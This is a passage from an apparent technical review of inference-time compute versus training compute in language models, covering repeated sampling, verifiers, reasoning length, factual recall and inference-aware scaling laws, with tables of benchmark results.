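| 7B, weighted vote | 32 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 43.5% |
| 34B, weighted vote | 8 | 1.52 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 41.0% |

The comparison using plain voting needs no correction, and the small model scores slightly higher with slightly less compute. On GSM8K, however, the larger model leads by 84.3% to 80.0%. With weighted voting, the small model appears to do better, but it uses more than twice the compute. The 34-billion-parameter model could have drawn 19 samples instead of 8 with the same 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so this comparison doesn't show which model is the better choice.

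Wu and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the general method behind AlphaZero. It did worse than simple sampling at every compute budget because it used much of its compute exploring paths that never became finished solutions. Their own method, REBASE, uses the verifier to score each partial solution and generates more continuations from the better ones. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% with 32 REBASE samples, compared with 45.5% with 256 ordinary samples, which took about seven times the compute. REBASE also improved the larger model, which reached 49.2% with 32 samples, using nearly five times the compute of the smaller one.

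In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues compared five models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Small models did best at low budgets but then levelled off, and larger models overtook them. The fitted relation between inference compute C and the best model size N was log₁₀C = 1.19 log₁₀N + 2.03. By this formula, the best use of ten times the inference compute is to run a model about seven times as large and generate about 1.4 times as many tokens, rather than keep the small model and generate ten times as many samples.

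### When many samples from a small model are enough

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used far more repeated sampling, up to 10,000 answers per problem. (This is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown of the poker experiments.) They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 by pass@k, which assumes that a correct answer can always be recognised. At equal inference compute, the small model always solved more problems on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs that a computer can check. On the programming problems in CodeContests, the larger model was almost always better.

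The curves that Brown and colleagues fitted help to explain the difference. They found that pass@k often follows the formula exp(−a/k^b), in which a larger a means a weaker start and a larger b means faster improvement with more samples. Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, a thesis that extends the work, gives these values:

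| Task | a, 8B | b, 8B | a, 70B | b, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CodeContests | 3.88 | 0.11 | 2.52 | 0.11 |

The small model needs k samples to match one from the larger model, where k^b is the ratio of the two values of a. On MATH, k is (1.33/0.75)^(1/0.43), or about 4. One sample from the 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as nearly 9 from the 8-billion-parameter one. With a perfect verifier, the small model therefore does as well for less than half the inference compute, and it also takes less compute to train, so there is no trade-off here.

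On CodeContests the same calculation gives about 50 samples (anywhere from about 40 to 60, given the rounding in b), which take nearly six times the inference compute of one answer from the larger model. The exchange rate is about 0.8. Meta trained both models on roughly the same amount of text, so the matching rule of Snell and colleagues applies, and it allows the small model 50 samples when R is below about 0.5. A lightly used system would therefore do better with the small model even on contest programming, as long as it could run tests on every attempt.

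All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained too little code. But the 160-million-parameter Pythia went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

The method also fixed bugs in ordinary software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, fixed 15.9% of the bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best published system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt, and by the time of the thesis the record was 55%. At 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and fixed 29.6%. One attempt per bug cost $39 with GPT-4o and fixed 24.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. These results rely on each project's own tests to identify the successful fix, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such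 tests.

### Finding the correct answer

Most of the benefit of large sample counts disappears without a perfect verifier. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of answers chosen by a vote or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

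Wu and colleagues proved that the accuracy of voting levels off as the number of samples grows, because the vote settles on the model's single most probable answer. Accuracy converges exponentially fast to the share of problems on which that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

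Better verification can raise that limit, but it also takes compute. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, using language models that reason step by step in writing about whether a solution is correct. Each check took about twice as many tokens as the solution. The compute for S solutions with V checks each is therefore proportional to S(1 + 2V), and checking one solution 32 times takes about 64 times as much compute as writing it.

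Verification matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, so it looked efficient in earlier studies, which compared methods at the same number of solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared the two at equal compute and found verification less efficient. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, verification needed eight times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, it nearly doubled voting's best score, but with 256 times the compute.

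Verification is worthwhile mainly when the budget is large and the problems are hard. For the best results, the number of solutions should grow as compute to the power 0.57 and the number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. Ten times the compute would then go to about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. A model that Singhi and colleagues trained to verify needed up to 16 times less compute than one without that training to reach the same accuracy.

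Brown's thesis cites work in which drawing more samples made the overall result worse, because the verifier often passed wrong answers and wrong answers were penalized. In the thesis's own experiments on software bugs, the system could not see the official tests. Instead, the model wrote its own tests and made the final choice, which recovered about half of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among ten.

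### One billion parameters against 405 billion

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with 512 samples per problem and a verifier, scored 72.2% on a set of 500 MATH questions, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.4% with a single chain of thought. On AIME 2024, the 1-billion model scored 10.0% and the 405-billion model 23.3%. A 3-billion model with search beat the 405-billion model on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH and 30.0% on AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 3-billion model's lead on that test was two problems.

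Liu and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model used less inference compute than the 405-billion-parameter model, 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs against 4.25 × 10¹⁷, and less than a hundredth as much compute in total, counting both training and inference. The total is misleading for a deployed model because it combines all of the training compute with the inference for one benchmark of a few hundred questions, so inference barely affects it. The small model's inference figure also looks incomplete. It is about what a 3-billion-parameter model needs to write 256 solutions of 400 tokens for each of 500 problems, which suggests that it leaves out the verifier. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier read every token once, the small system would use more than twice the inference compute of the 405-billion-parameter model.

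The verifiers in the study had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model whose answers it scored. Verifier size affected the results. A 7-billion Qwen model scored 88.0% on MATH with a 7-billion verifier and 91.0% with a 72-billion one. Using the 72-billion verifier still requires training and running a large model.

Verifiers also transferred poorly between models. Liu and colleagues found that search with some verifiers did worse than a simple majority vote, because those verifiers had been trained on a different model's solutions. One gave high scores to short solutions, which led the search to wrong answers. Snell and colleagues had already found that a verifier trained on outputs from another company's model was easy to fool.

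The study does include a comparison in which every model gets search, although it isn't the one in the title. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on MATH:

| Parameters | One chain of thought | Majority vote | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

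Search raised the smallest model's score by 45 points and the largest model's by 8. The gap between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models shrank from 7 points to less than 1, so the small model remains competitive on this benchmark even when the large one can search. Part of the reason may be that the scores are approaching 100%, which leaves the large model little room to improve. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, only 36.7% with the largest verifier, also suggests this. The large model's results on AIME with search would be more informative than another comparison on MATH.

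### When the larger model also thinks

A reasoning model does much of its search inside one long chain of thought, so a single answer from it is a stronger baseline than a greedy answer from PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues tested a small model against two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The small model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on 800,000 of R1's reasoning samples.

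| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| Distilled 7B with search | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| o1, one answer | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The larger models in this comparison could reason at length, and the small one still matched them. It beat R1 by about one problem on AIME and trailed it on MATH. Liu and colleagues estimate that the small model used a fifth of R1's inference compute and about an eightieth of its training compute, but the training figure covers only the small model's own pretraining. The small model learned to reason from R1's output, so it could not have existed without R1's training. The comparison is a good argument for serving the distilled model if a company already has R1, but it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped training R1.

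The larger models still gave only one answer each, although reasoning models can also gain from outside search. Singhi and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, on AIME 2025. Having the model verify its own solutions took four times as much compute as majority voting to match its accuracy, and 16 times as much to improve on it by 2.5%. Those multiples are smaller than the 8 and 128 they measured for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, but the gain was also smaller and the tests differ. Letting R1 vote over its own answers would probably raise its score, and might erase the distilled model's narrow lead on AIME.

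Long chains and parallel samples also differ in ways that FLOPs don't measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster by voting over parallel answers than by extending one chain, even though the single chain used fewer tokens. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues more broadly that research on these methods generally optimises compute and neglects the performance of the whole system.

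## Experiments on difficulty and knowledge

The exchange rates reported so far range from below 0.05 on easy mathematics questions to about 1.2 in Hex. The rate depends partly on how often the model succeeds in a single attempt and partly on whether the answer requires a fact the model may never have stored.

### Difficulty as a success rate

Snell and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty, which they measured by the share of attempts that a particular model got right. If that share is p, the model needs ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) independent attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer, or about 0.69/p when p is small. That is 69 attempts at a success rate of 1 in 100, and about 693,000 at 1 in a million. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 10²⁰ FLOPs to make 693,000 attempts, or about 1/6,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

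The exchange rate depends on how much p rises with extra training. Suppose a developer uses ten times the training compute to train a model with 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the text. Each attempt then takes 3.2 times as much compute. The table gives the exchange rate for three hypothetical questions.

| Success per attempt, smaller model | Success per attempt, larger model | Attempts for an even chance | Smaller model's inference compute relative to the larger model's | Exchange rate |
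|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 4 and 2 | 0.6 times | Below 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 69 and 7 | 3.1 times | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 693,000 and 69 | 3,200 times | 3.5 |

On the first question, the smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run, so there is no trade-off. On the last question, reducing training compute tenfold increases inference compute more than a thousandfold.

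Success rates fall quickly as solutions get longer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, a 44-step solution succeeds about once in 100 attempts and a 131-step solution about once in a million. Training that raised per-step accuracy to 95% would increase the longer solution's success rate to about 1 in 830, so fewer than 600 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. A checker that caught each wrong step as it happened would help even more, because the model would have to repeat only that step.

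Very low success rates are also hard to measure. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem. This puts the success rate on each problem below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, but 10,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero.

### Recognising the right answer

The attempt counts above assume that someone can pick out the correct answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model's success rate is p, the share of accepted answers that are correct is p/(p + (1 − p)f). With f at 1%, about half of accepted answers are correct when p is 1 in 100, but only about 1 in 10,000 are correct when p is 1 in a million. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change the share that are correct.

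On hard problems, where the model is rarely right, a checker's error rate has to be about as low as the model's success rate. Proof checkers and thorough software tests can be this accurate. Majority voting usually can't, because a rare correct answer seldom wins the vote.

A model that doesn't know a fact gains little from guessing repeatedly. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the plausible range for an institution's founding year spans about 500 years. A model with no other information would have a 1-in-500 chance of being right on each guess, and would need 347 guesses for an even chance of including the right year. The guesses alone wouldn't show which one was right, and anyone who could look up the year wouldn't need them.

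### Thinking longer about facts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove a limit on how much thinking can help with such questions. They assume that the answer can't be inferred from anything else and that all m possible answers are equally likely. Without outside sources, everything a model writes comes from the question and the model's weights, so no number of tokens or samples can contain more information about the answer than the weights do.

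Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns this into an upper limit on accuracy of (I + 1)/log₂ m, where I is the number of bits the weights hold about the answer and m is the number of possible answers. For 500 possible years, log₂ m is about 9, so a model with 3 bits can't be right more than about 45% of the time. The limit is loose, since it allows 11% accuracy with no information, while guessing gives 0.2%. It doesn't limit accuracy in mathematics in the same way, because the statement of a problem already determines the answer, and the model has to derive it.

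The proof doesn't show how much of a model's stored information a quick answer retrieves. If it misses a lot, thinking can still help. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 14 reasoning models without access to search, using short factual questions from two benchmarks (SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric) and questions that combine several facts from a third (FRAMES). They lengthened the reasoning through the models' own settings or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped.

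For most models, longer reasoning made little difference to accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut off their reasoning before it finished. Voting over 15 samples added 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA and nothing for o3-mini.

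Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers, because models answered questions they had declined with shorter reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points between low and high reasoning effort. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort.

Comparing some thinking with none gives different results. This table shows Zhao and colleagues' figures for SimpleQA. The last two columns, calculated from their data, leave out questions that the model declined to answer.

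| Model | Average thinking tokens | Correct, without thinking | Correct, with thinking | Correct when it answered, without thinking | Correct when it answered, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |

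GPT-5 answered more questions and was right more often when it did, so thinking seems to have improved its recall. Gemini and Claude mainly answered more questions, with about the same accuracy. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four, probably had few of these facts to recall. The paper's title therefore fits the change from short to long thinking better than the change from no thinking to some thinking.

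### Recalling facts the model has stored

Two Google Research studies from 2026, with some authors in common, examined why a little thinking helps. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can produce on request. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage for each, cut off just before the fact. A model that usually supplied the missing words, or answered a question placed after the same passage, counted as having stored the fact. To count as knowing it, the model also had to correctly answer four separate questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

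GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, since a fact counted as stored if a model succeeded once with the passage, but as known only if the model succeeded on all four questions. The passage may also have helped some models guess. Even so, the difference between stored and unstored facts is what one would expect if thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

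In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning improves factual recall by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% the model reached with real reasoning. A single copy of the sentence did worse, so the extra computation itself seems to matter. The benefit grew with the filler's length until about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

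The content of the reasoning helped too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after listing the other nine.

Reasoning with at least one false statement led to a correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% when every statement was true. Keeping only the reasoning whose facts passed a check would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the checks relied on web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly.

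### How many facts a model can hold

When a model hasn't stored a fact, the usual remedy in training is more parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used artificial data to measure how much models can store, and found a maximum of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Storing a founding year drawn from 500 possibilities takes 9 bits, or four to five parameters, plus whatever is needed to link the year to the right institution.

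Real models fall far short of this because a fact has to appear often enough in training for the model to store it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. An S-shaped curve in α log P + β log S, where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Before the curve levels off, ten times the parameters raised quality in the Llama family by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. The number of works is only a rough proxy for what the models saw in training.

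Li measured the effect of size on a wider range of facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 points of accuracy. Part of this relation comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. However, SimpleQA's questions weren't selected this way, and accuracy on them had a similarly strong relation to size in the ten models with published scores.

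Models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning but hardly at all at recalling facts. In Li's data, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at constant size, while the trend for obscure facts was indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods therefore let a small model replace a larger one in reasoning, but the small model still knows fewer facts.

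Li's results also give a rough exchange rate for facts. Across 30 pairs of models, thinking added 2.3 points on average, about the same gain as from 1.4 times the parameters. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, a model that much larger takes 1.9 times the training compute. A short question and answer might take 50 tokens, and thinking as long as in Zhao and colleagues' tests would raise that roughly tenfold. The smaller model with thinking would then use about seven times the inference compute of the larger one without it, an exchange rate of about 3. The effect of thinking ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and some models lost points because thinking made them decline more questions. Thinking made no difference in the most obscure tier.

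The link between knowledge and inference compute is weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that total parameter count predicted these models' factual accuracy better than active parameter count did. Such a model can store more facts without using more FLOPs per token, although the operator still needs memory for all the parameters.

### Dividing training between parameters and text

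The best split of a training budget between parameters and text also depends on the skill. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions, and did the same for programming tasks. The best size for knowledge questions had more parameters, and so less training text, than the usual optimum, while programming tasks needed fewer parameters and more text.

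The training mix could have caused this, since it contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mix at the smallest compute budget. Adding knowledge-rich text raised the best model size for knowledge, and adding code raised it for code. But when the two shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code. They suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

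This makes overtraining less attractive for knowledge than for code. Training a smaller model on more text saves inference compute, but it shifts the balance between parameters and data toward the optimum for code and away from the optimum for knowledge. It is uncertain how much this matters for today's models. The optimum for knowledge was skewed most toward parameters at small compute budgets, and the largest budget in the study was about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's. Code is also only a stand-in for reasoning in general.

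### Looking facts up

A search tool removes the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved, because it brings in information that isn't in the model's weights. They tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are obscure items that meet several conditions. With search, more inference compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

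Retrieved text adds to inference compute like any other input, at about 2N FLOPs per token. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads 10,000 tokens of search results uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the same as a 70-billion-parameter model processing 1,000 tokens. By Li's measure, the tenfold increase in model size would add about 16 points on obscure facts. Search could supply any fact in the collection if the model finds the right document and reads it correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested search with only one model, so their experiment doesn't show how much training the search replaces.

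Longer thinking may help more with interpreting evidence than with deciding what to look for. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), models pressed buttons to find out which of four was biased toward red. Extended reasoning reduced losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 points, but losses from testing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. The task is much simpler than a web search, so this is weak evidence about real retrieval.

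### Which compute helps with which task

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared kinds of task by dividing the accuracy points gained from thinking by the factor by which thinking multiplied the tokens generated. For GPT-5.2 at medium effort, the result was 8.0 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 3.3 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that they class as knowledge recall. Going from medium to the highest effort added 2.3 points on AIME for a little over twice the tokens and 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro for about six times the tokens, but lowered the LiveCodeBench score by half a point.

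This measure penalises any benchmark on which models already score well without thinking. The benchmark classes are also debatable. Wani and colleagues count GPQA Diamond as knowledge recall, while Li calls it reasoning-heavy, and most real tasks need both recall and reasoning.

Evidence on unverifiable tasks is indirect because experimenters need an answer key to score results. Most of it comes from mathematics problems on which the system had to choose an answer without seeing the key.

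| Type of task | What more inference compute does | What more training compute does |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and multi-step, such as formal proofs or programs with tests | Helps most here. Repeated sampling let small models match larger ones on mathematics, and Wani and colleagues found the largest gain per token on AIME. | Makes each attempt more likely to succeed, which saves samples on every later query. |
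| Unverifiable, with no reliable check on the answer | Helps at first, then levels off once voting settles on the model's most common answer. | Makes the most common answer right more often. |
| Fact-bound | Brief thinking recovers some stored facts (40–65% of those not recalled directly, in Calderon and colleagues' reasoning models). Longer thinking adds little, but search can supply missing facts. | Stores more facts, mainly through more parameters. Li found about 16 points per tenfold increase. |
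| Beyond the model's reach | Does almost nothing. The Pythia models solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. | Can raise the success rate far enough for sampling to become useful. |

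## Pretraining experiments that count the cost of use

The comparisons so far covered how best to run models that were already trained. A developer who knows roughly how much a model will be used can also choose its size and amount of training text accordingly. Until early 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers chose the combination that minimised training compute. Demand for ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made inference a large part of their costs, and they turned to smaller models trained on more text. Sardana and colleagues worked out how far this shift should go for models that answer each query once, and Roberts and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on sampling, did the same for models that answer each query many times.

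### The best model for a given volume of use

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training compute. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D_train, that reach it with the least combined training and inference compute, 6N·D_train + 2N·D_inference.

Each parameter takes compute on every token the model ever processes, while an extra training token takes compute only once, so heavier use favours a smaller model trained on more text. With the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the best model satisfies

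α·A/N^α = (1 + R/3)·β·B/D^β

where R is the inference load. The left side is the gain in loss from a slightly larger model, and β·B/D^β is the gain from slightly more text. If nobody uses the model, R is zero, the two gains are equal, and the result is Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum. At R = 3, where training and inference take equal compute, the model should be so small that enlarging it would help twice as much as adding text. Sardana and colleagues proved that the equation has no general solution in closed form, so they solve it numerically.

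Light use hardly changes the best choice of model size and training data. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model over 10¹¹ tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much text, which saves less than 1% of the total compute. Heavier use changes the choice a great deal, as the table shows for models that match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model. By the published constants, that 30-billion-parameter model needs 1.56 trillion training tokens. The row for 10 trillion tokens of use is Sardana and colleagues' case, and the other rows follow from the same equation.

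| Tokens served | Best number of parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, relative to the 30B model | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 1 | None |
| 1 trillion | 23.7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.02 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.29 | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 7.8 billion | 16 trillion | 2.7 | 63% |

Sardana and colleagues use an average length of 285 tokens for a question and its answer together, so ten trillion tokens is about 35 billion requests. At that volume, the smaller model takes 29% more training compute and 55% less inference compute.

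A developer has to choose a model's size before knowing how much it will be used. Training the 13.6-billion-parameter model and then serving only 1 trillion tokens uses about 17% more compute than the best choice, while training the 23.7-billion-parameter model and then serving 10 trillion uses about 20% more. A tenfold forecasting error in either direction therefore wastes less compute than the heaviest users could save.

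The calculation also assumes that demand depends only on quality. A smaller model of the same quality answers faster, so it may attract more use, which would be another reason to shrink it. Sardana and colleagues' calculation in dollars favours even smaller models, because chips generate text inefficiently.

### How small the model can get

In the blog post *Go smol or go home*, Harm de Vries (2023) had already calculated how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to match the loss of a compute-optimal one. At any compute budget, the percentage depends only on the model's size relative to the optimum. A model of three-quarters the optimal size needs 2.8% more training compute, one of half the size 20% more, and one of a quarter the size 188% more. De Vries proposed a critical model size at about 30% of the optimum, where the extra compute reaches 100%, and thought going much lower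 would be nearly impossible in practice. The post describes this as a region of diminishing returns, not a hard threshold. In the table above, the model for 100 trillion tokens is already below the critical size, at 26% of the optimum.

Sardana and colleagues tested whether small models stop improving with more training data. They trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling across the whole range of ratios, and average accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks rose as loss fell. They found no evidence for a critical model size.

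Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, though. The next size up stopped at 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the only 6-billion-parameter run used the usual ratio of 20. The results also conflict with de Vries less than they seem to. A small model's loss can keep falling indefinitely without reaching that of a larger one, and the loss formula itself implies a minimum size, which is about a tenth of the optimum with the published constants. To rule out a critical size, an experiment would have to show that small models can match the loss of particular larger ones, at sizes that developers use.

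*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports difficulty scaling up the training text for a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. The developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens and suspect that it had too little capacity. They didn't isolate the cause, though, and other developers' models of similar size did better.

Sardana and colleagues also found that the usual way of fitting the loss formula overestimates the benefit of extra training text. They first fitted the formula to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, about the range that Hoffmann and colleagues had covered, and then added progressively longer runs. The predicted benefit shrank with each addition. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, so the formula may be too simple for such a wide range.

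The size of the error matters for anyone planning a small model. In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon redid de Vries's calculation using the constants from the replication of Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. The table compares that result with de Vries's and with the result implied by Sardana and colleagues' constants.

| Source of the constants | Extra training compute at half the optimal size | At a quarter |
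|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 20% | 188% |
| Replication of the same data | 26% | 362% |
| Sardana and colleagues, runs up to 100 tokens per parameter | 6% | 27% |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs | 13% | 81% |

A developer who relied on Sardana and colleagues' ordinary runs would underestimate the extra training for a quarter-size model by a factor of three. Even with the long runs included, their data imply less extra compute for shrinking a model than the constants they used for their own recommendations. The two groups used different text and model designs, so this gap is unsurprising. In all four rows, halving the model takes little extra compute, but the estimates for much smaller models vary widely. With the replication's constants, Educating Silicon calculates that a model at 20% of the optimal size needs 15 times the training compute, and one at 15%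 almost 600,000 times.

### Training a model that will be sampled repeatedly

In all these calculations, a smaller model has to match the larger one with a single answer. A model that samples several answers can be worse at each attempt and still do as well overall. Roberts and colleagues account for this in their Train-to-Test scaling laws. They cap training compute (6ND) and, separately, the inference compute of k samples (2Nk per token served), then look for the best N, D and k within both caps.

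They predict the result in two ways. The simpler one adds a term to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task, so it falls as pass@k rises. G and γ, like the other constants, come from fitting the formula to real models. Because k shrinks as N grows, the new term penalises large models. At the optimum,

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + γ·G/k^γ

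The right side now includes the gain from drawing slightly more samples. As in Sardana and colleagues' equation, the extra term leads to a smaller model, one that would still improve noticeably if it were larger.

The other method predicts accuracy directly. It starts from the ordinary loss formula and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into an average chance of success per sample. A second fitted function converts the loss into a measure of how widely that chance, p, varies between questions. These two numbers define a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the predicted pass@k.

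Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these, 85 came from an earlier scaling study, and the team trained the other 21 on much more text per parameter. Both methods favoured much smaller and longer-trained models than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter does, and the accuracy method favoured even smaller and longer-trained models than the other method. Models chosen by the Chinchilla rule sometimes got worse with more training compute, because the inference budget allowed fewer samples from a larger model.

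When fitted to the 85 ordinary models alone, the loss method predicted the results of the 21 overtrained models with an error of 2.8%, and the accuracy method with an error of 8.4%. Both methods predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

They also compared real models at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token. The inference budget allows about 27 samples from a model with 37 million parameters but only one from a model with 901 million. The table gives pass@k on eight tasks, with the number of samples set by the inference budget. Other language models wrote the questions for the last four tasks.

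| Task | Best overtrained model | Its size and samples | Chinchilla-optimal model | Its size and samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% | 37M, 27 | 27.3% | 455M, 2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.4% | 37M, 27 | 0.30% | 901M, 1 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 1.2% | 37M, 27 | 0.22% | 611M, 2 |
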